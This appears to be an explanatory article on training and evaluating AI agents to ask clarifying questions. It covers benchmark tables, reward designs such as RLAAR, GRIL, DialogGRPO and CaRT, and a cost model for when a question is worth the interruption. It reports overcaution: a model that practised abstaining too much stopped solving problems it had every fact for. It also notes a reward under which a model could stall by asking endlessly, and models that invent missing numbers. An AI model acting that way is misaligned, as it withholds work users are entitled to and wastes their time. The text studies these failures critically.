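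*SWE-Clar* instructed its agents to clarify important details, so it doesn't test whether they would ask unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026) also tells its agents to ask when something is unclear. It makes short programming tasks unclear by removing the goal or a constraint, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one.

*Ambig-SWE* tests when coding agents decide to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a complete bug report or a shortened one, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The mild instructions allowed questions if anything was unclear, while the strong ones described them as critical to success. In the table, a missed question means the agent didn't ask about a shortened report, and a needless one means it asked about a complete report.

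| Model | Missed, mild | Needless, mild | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with stronger encouragement. Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek-v2 asked less, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but they show why a designer can't rely on instructions alone. An instruction can make an agent ask more often without making it better at recognising when something is missing.

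### Paying a model to wait

The simplest training design sometimes rewards the model for declining to answer. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called RLAAR, which reveals mathematics and programming problems piece by piece, as in Laban's conversations. In most training conversations the model eventually receives every piece, but the rest end while facts are still missing. Only the model's last response is rewarded. It earns 1 for a correct solution if the problem is complete, or for the word "Abstain" if it isn't.

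The design teaches the model to wait because the model can't tell which message will be the last. If the conversation ends while a fact is still missing, abstaining earns 1 and guessing earns 0. If it continues, neither response earns anything directly, but a wrong guess stays in the conversation and may mislead the model later. Abstaining is therefore better in both cases. Once the last fact arrives, abstaining earns 0 and the model has to solve the problem.

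Early in training, the model rarely reaches a correct answer in long conversations, so Li and colleagues start with complete problems, then use problems split into two pieces, three, and eventually five. The model advances to the next stage when its recent average reward reaches 80% of its early average on complete problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without these stages did worse on both of the measures below.

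The first measure is the model's accuracy when the pieces arrive one at a time, divided by its accuracy when they all arrive in one message. The second is how often the model abstains in conversations that end early. Both are averages for Qwen3-8B over four kinds of task.

| Training | Accuracy retained | Abstained when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 33.5% |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 49.0% |
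| RLAAR | 75.1% | 73.4% |

Imitation increased abstention without reducing the harm from piecemeal information, while RLAAR improved both. Although the model trained only on mathematics and programming, its accuracy on database queries with piecemeal information also rose from 46.1% to 63.2%.

Li and colleagues call the second measure "calibrated abstention", which is a generous name. It counts only conversations in which abstaining is right, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. The danger is visible in their experiments with the smaller model, which varied the share of training conversations that ended early:

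| Share ending early | Accuracy retained | Abstained when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When no conversations ended early, the model was rewarded only for accuracy, and it abstained less than it had before training. It abstained so readily when half of them ended early that it no longer solved problems even when it had every fact. Abstaining is easier to learn than solving a problem, so a model that practices it too much stops trying to solve problems.

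RLAAR teaches a model to wait for missing information but not to ask for it, because the simulated user supplies the next piece regardless of the model's reply. In the web shop, an agent that answers "not yet" without saying what it needs could leave the owner waiting for a patch while the agent waits for information.

### Paying a model to notice a missing premise

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect pausing to its benefit. They remove a sentence containing a number from a school mathematics problem, making it unsolvable. Untrained models often flag the gap with something like "we need to know", then invent the number and carry on. In preliminary tests, more than 47% of the text came after the first sign of doubt.

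The GRIL method gives the model up to four turns. If a problem is missing a sentence and the model replies that the information is insufficient, the training program supplies the sentence and the model can solve the problem. If the model attempts a solution instead, it gets negative feedback. Half of the training problems are complete, and requesting information on those deducts 2 points.

For an incomplete problem, noticing the gap immediately earns 0.3 points, and each earlier turn halves this. A correct solution after the clarification earns up to 0.7 more. A model that guesses first and pauses on the second turn therefore loses only 0.15 points. If $m$ is the model's probability that a premise is missing, pausing immediately pays better than guessing first when

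$$0.15\,m > 2(1-m),$$

which requires $m$ to be above about 93%. This is a strict threshold, and it suits problems in which a missing number is easy to spot. On an equal mixture of complete and incomplete problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B noticed 86% of the gaps after training, up from 42%, and 96% of its requests were justified. By those figures, it made a needless request on only about 3.5% of complete problems.

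The next table gives the share of incomplete problems that each model eventually solved.

| Model | No training | Told that facts may be missing | Imitation training | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 72.8% |

GRIL did best with every model, but the gap from the first column overstates how much training contributed. With Qwen3-1.7B, a warning in the instructions produced most of the gain, and GRIL added about six points. Part of the improvement also came from better mathematics, as Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on ordinary complete problems rose from 52.0% to 69.7%.

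Qwen2.5-3B detected slightly more of the missing premises after imitation training than after GRIL (90.3% versus 88.0%), but it solved almost 11 points fewer problems. GRIL's advantage for this model must come from what the model did after receiving the missing fact, and Kamiński and colleagues also found most of the remaining difficulty at that stage.

GRIL doesn't teach a model to choose its questions either, because the request is a fixed phrase and the program always responds with the right sentence. An agent in the shop, though, has to decide whether to ask about the error message, the date format or the time of the last good export.

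### Scoring one question

To train that choice, a designer needs a score for each question. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks designed by professionals in 25 fields. They showed the model the goal and the background facts, but hid the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document. The model could ask a simulated user up to five questions. A question earned 1 point if answering it required at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise.

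GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation, and a judging model compared it with a checklist. The documents satisfied 65% of the checklist when the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 asked the questions, 50% when the untrained version did, 46% when the version trained by imitation did, and 51% when GPT-4o did. Three human annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini, and preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%. They had been told to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, which is different from favouring questions that a busy person would want to answer.

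This score has three weaknesses. A trivial hidden fact earns as much as a decisive one. The formula doesn't exclude facts that an earlier answer revealed, so a repeated question could earn the point again. And because the hidden text includes the expert procedure, the model can earn points by asking the user to do the work. For a task about planning mathematics lessons, one of the trained model's questions began "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework". A simulated user can look up the answer, but a teacher who wanted help with a lesson plan might find the question annoying. Similarly, the export agent could ask the owner how to repair the date code.

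Zhang and colleagues' method, DialogGRPO, counts only new facts and also considers where a question leads. Before training, a stronger model that can see the hidden information proposes several questions at each point in a conversation. A simulated user answers them, and the program maps out the conversations that could follow. Each useful question then gets the score

$$R = Q + \alpha\,\min(n,\,n_{\max}),$$

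where $n$ is the number of new facts in the reply, $n_{\max}$ is a cap and $\alpha$ is a weight. $Q$ looks ahead. It is the average quality of the final answers that the conversation could still reach, minus a charge $\lambda$ for each further question.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, and the export agent has three candidate questions. Asking for the error message and what a correct file looks like gets two relevant facts and lets the agent give an answer of quality 0.8, so this question scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Asking only for the error message gets one fact. The agent then needs another question to reach the same quality, which subtracts $\lambda$, so the score is 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85. Asking which browser the owner uses gets nothing relevant, so the method assigns it the average $Q$ of the other two questions minus $\lambda$, or 0.725. The group-normalised advantages are about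 +1.26, −0.07 and −1.19.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the look-ahead term, the final answers covered less of what the user wanted, and the coverage score on queries with an unclear goal fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Without the immediate reward for new facts, the agent gathered fewer facts per question. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues apply a related idea to software and base the reward for questions on which missing details affect whether a task succeeds.

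The table shows how often different versions of Qwen3.5-27B began with a question. UoT is a planning method that estimates uncertainty while the model is in use.

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| UoT | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Imitating the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
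| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the instruction, the model asked slightly more often about complete queries than about those with an unclear goal, but training taught it to distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the comparison of questions, which they say discourages asking when every available question is poor. But normalised advantages average zero however poor the questions are, so the comparison can't discourage asking in general. The imitation version used no such comparison and asked needless questions almost as rarely, so the model probably learned when to answer from the example conversations.

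Better questions don't explain all of the improvement in answers. Coverage rose by 0.15 on queries with an unclear goal, but it also rose by 0.16 on complete queries, where the trained model hardly ever asked. The gain was clearly larger, at 0.29, only on queries that had an unclear goal and also lacked details. The habit of asking transferred only partly to AmbigQA, a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of them, up from 1.1%.

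### Teaching an agent when it has enough

Agents also have to learn when to stop asking, and CaRT trains this decision with pairs of nearly identical conversations. Liu and colleagues used simulated conversations between doctors and patients, and had a diagnostic model attempt each case 50 times after every reply. They looked for a reply that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, then replaced the last question, which had prompted that reply, with one that kept the success rate below 30%. They labeled the original conversation "terminate" and the altered one "continue".

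In the shop example, both conversations might start with the owner's complaint and two routine questions. In one, the agent then asks for the error message, which identifies the faulty line. In the other, it asks which browser the owner uses. The conversations are equally long and differ only in the last exchange, so the agent can't infer the right decision from length or tone.

Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary examples does use length as a clue, since its tendency to stop rose steadily as a conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. A model trained on paired conversations became much more likely to stop at the reply that made a diagnosis possible. In the main medical test, CaRT stopped at points with higher diagnostic success than a fixed-length rule that asked the same number of questions on average. The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary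 examples did about as well as that rule. On skin diseases, which were not in the training data, both did worse than the rule, while CaRT still beat it by a smaller margin.

CaRT also trains the model to explain each decision, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In a direct test on 102 paired conversations, the untrained model chose correctly 57% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85% without explanations but only 66% with them. Training with explanations did better when a simple classifier read the decision from the model's internal state, but that comparison used only about 30 conversations.

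Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning after the paired examples. The model earned +1 for stopping when the diagnostic success rate was at least 50% or continuing when it was lower, and −1 for the opposite choices. This training made conversations longer. Unlike the earlier stopping condition, the reward doesn't depend on whether another question would help. If no question could identify a patient's illness, the model would keep earning points for asking. The evaluation left out conversations in which success never reached 10%, so it doesn't test for this kind of stalling.

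### When a question is worth the interruption

A needless question takes the user's time and attention, and may ask for private information that the task doesn't require. Suppose an agent is about to act and has probability $p$ of having understood the user correctly. A mistake would cost the user $H$, a question costs $c$, and the user's answer would settle the matter. Under the earlier stopping condition, the agent should ask when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of the question:

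$$(1-p)H > c.$$

Suppose an export agent is 95% sure what a shop's owner wants, and the owner would need two minutes to answer a question. The agent might be about to change the date format on a test copy of the shop, a change the owner could reverse in ten minutes. Or it might be about to delete old export files that have no backup and would take 20 hours to rebuild.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss at 95% confidence | Better choice | Confidence needed to act without asking |
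|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the test copy | 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Act | 80% |
| Delete the files | 1,200 minutes | 60 minutes | Ask | 99.8% |

A single confidence threshold for both actions would be wrong for at least one of them. Asking before each of 50 small changes to the test copy would take 100 minutes of the owner's time to prevent an expected 25 minutes of repairs.

A third option is to make the action reversible by copying the files first. If copying delays the owner by one minute and restoring the files would take ten minutes, the expected loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 minutes, which makes this option slightly better than asking.

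None of the training rewards above makes this distinction. GRIL deducts 2 points for every needless request, and DialogGRPO penalizes every question equally, whatever the agent would do next. Zhang and colleagues recommend adjusting the settings that control how often an agent asks for each application. But an agent that both edits drafts and deletes files would need the penalty to vary within one application.

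The right amount of asking also depends on how often tasks lack information. Half of the reports in *Ambig-SWE* were incomplete, but a company with careful users might see far fewer. If 50 of 1,000 tasks were incomplete, then at Claude Sonnet 3.5's error rates from the earlier table, changing from mild to strong encouragement to ask would prevent about 36 missed questions and add 342 needless ones. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed question did nearly ten times as much harm as a needless one. If half the tasks were incomplete, it would be worthwhile even if a missed question did only slightly more than half as much harm as a needless one.

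An agent can avoid interrupting the user many times by looking for answers itself first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 4 questions per report, compared with 6 for Qwen 3 Coder, and obtained nearly as much information. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, then searched for the file even after being told. Questions also have to be ones the user can answer. DeepSeek-v2 asked about code details that the person who reported a bug often wouldn't know.

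Some methods use the reward to discourage needless turns. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first train a model to interrupt its reasoning with questions, then refine it with a simulated user and a reward that combines several goals. They report that this raised accuracy by up to 32.7% and cut reasoning and unnecessary turns by nearly half.

### Users who always answer

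Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users. In *SWE-Clar*, the simulated client has the complete requirements, and a second model checks each reply for accuracy before the coding agent receives it. VagueBench's user reveals every fact a question asks for, even several in one reply, and never loses patience. DialogGRPO penalizes turns but not the user's effort, which encourages the agent to put many questions into one message. A person may find that message no easier to answer than several short ones.

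Zhang and colleagues accept that their gains are probably an upper limit, because real users give partial answers, change the subject, refuse to elaborate or discover what they want only during the conversation. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

Asking questions can lower the expected score if users might give up before the document is written. In Huang and colleagues' technology tasks, the writer satisfied 41% of the checklist with no questions and 53% after the trained model's questions. Suppose each of five questions carries a 10% chance that the user gives up, leaving no document. The chance of finishing is then about 59%, and the expected score falls to 31%, which is worse than not asking. In social science, where questions raised the score from 46% to 83%, the expected score would be 49%, so asking would still help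 slightly. A reward that omits this risk trains the model to question users the same way in both fields.

Qiu and colleagues did test less helpful users. When the clarification came mixed with irrelevant chatter, GRIL training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 12.8% to 47.2%, compared with 61.6% on the same kind of problem with clean replies. When the user answered "I don't know", the trained model appropriately stopped instead of inventing a number 86.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% before training. None of the simulated users became irritated by repeated questions, so these tests can't show how many questions are too many.

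### An order of checks for the designer

A designer who wants to reward asking could work through these checks in order:

1. **Measure what the missing information is worth.** Run the agent with no questions, with questions and with complete instructions, as *SWE-Clar* does. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores of 6%, 49% and 75% show that asking matters and that better asking could still add up to 26 points. If the first and last scores were close, questions would only waste the user's time.
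2. **Let the agent look before it asks.** Claude Sonnet 4 needed a third fewer questions than Qwen 3 Coder because it read the code first.
3. **Train on complete and incomplete tasks, and vary the mixture.** RLAAR worked best when about 10% of conversations ended early. At 50%, the model stalled on problems it could have solved.
4. **Score what a question adds and where it leads.** Huang and colleagues' simpler score can reward a request for the user to do the work, and removing the look-ahead term from DialogGRPO made the final answers less complete.
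5. **Set the charge for asking according to the action.** At 95% confidence, the export agent should change a test copy without asking but should ask before deleting files that it can't restore.
6. **Count missed and needless questions separately.** An instruction to ask raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of questions on very vague queries to 47.2%, which looks like progress until one sees the 42.8% on complete ones.
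7. **Test with people, or at least with simulated users who can be vague, wrong or impatient.** Irrelevant chatter alone lowered the success rate of GRIL's smallest Qwen2.5 model by about 14 points.
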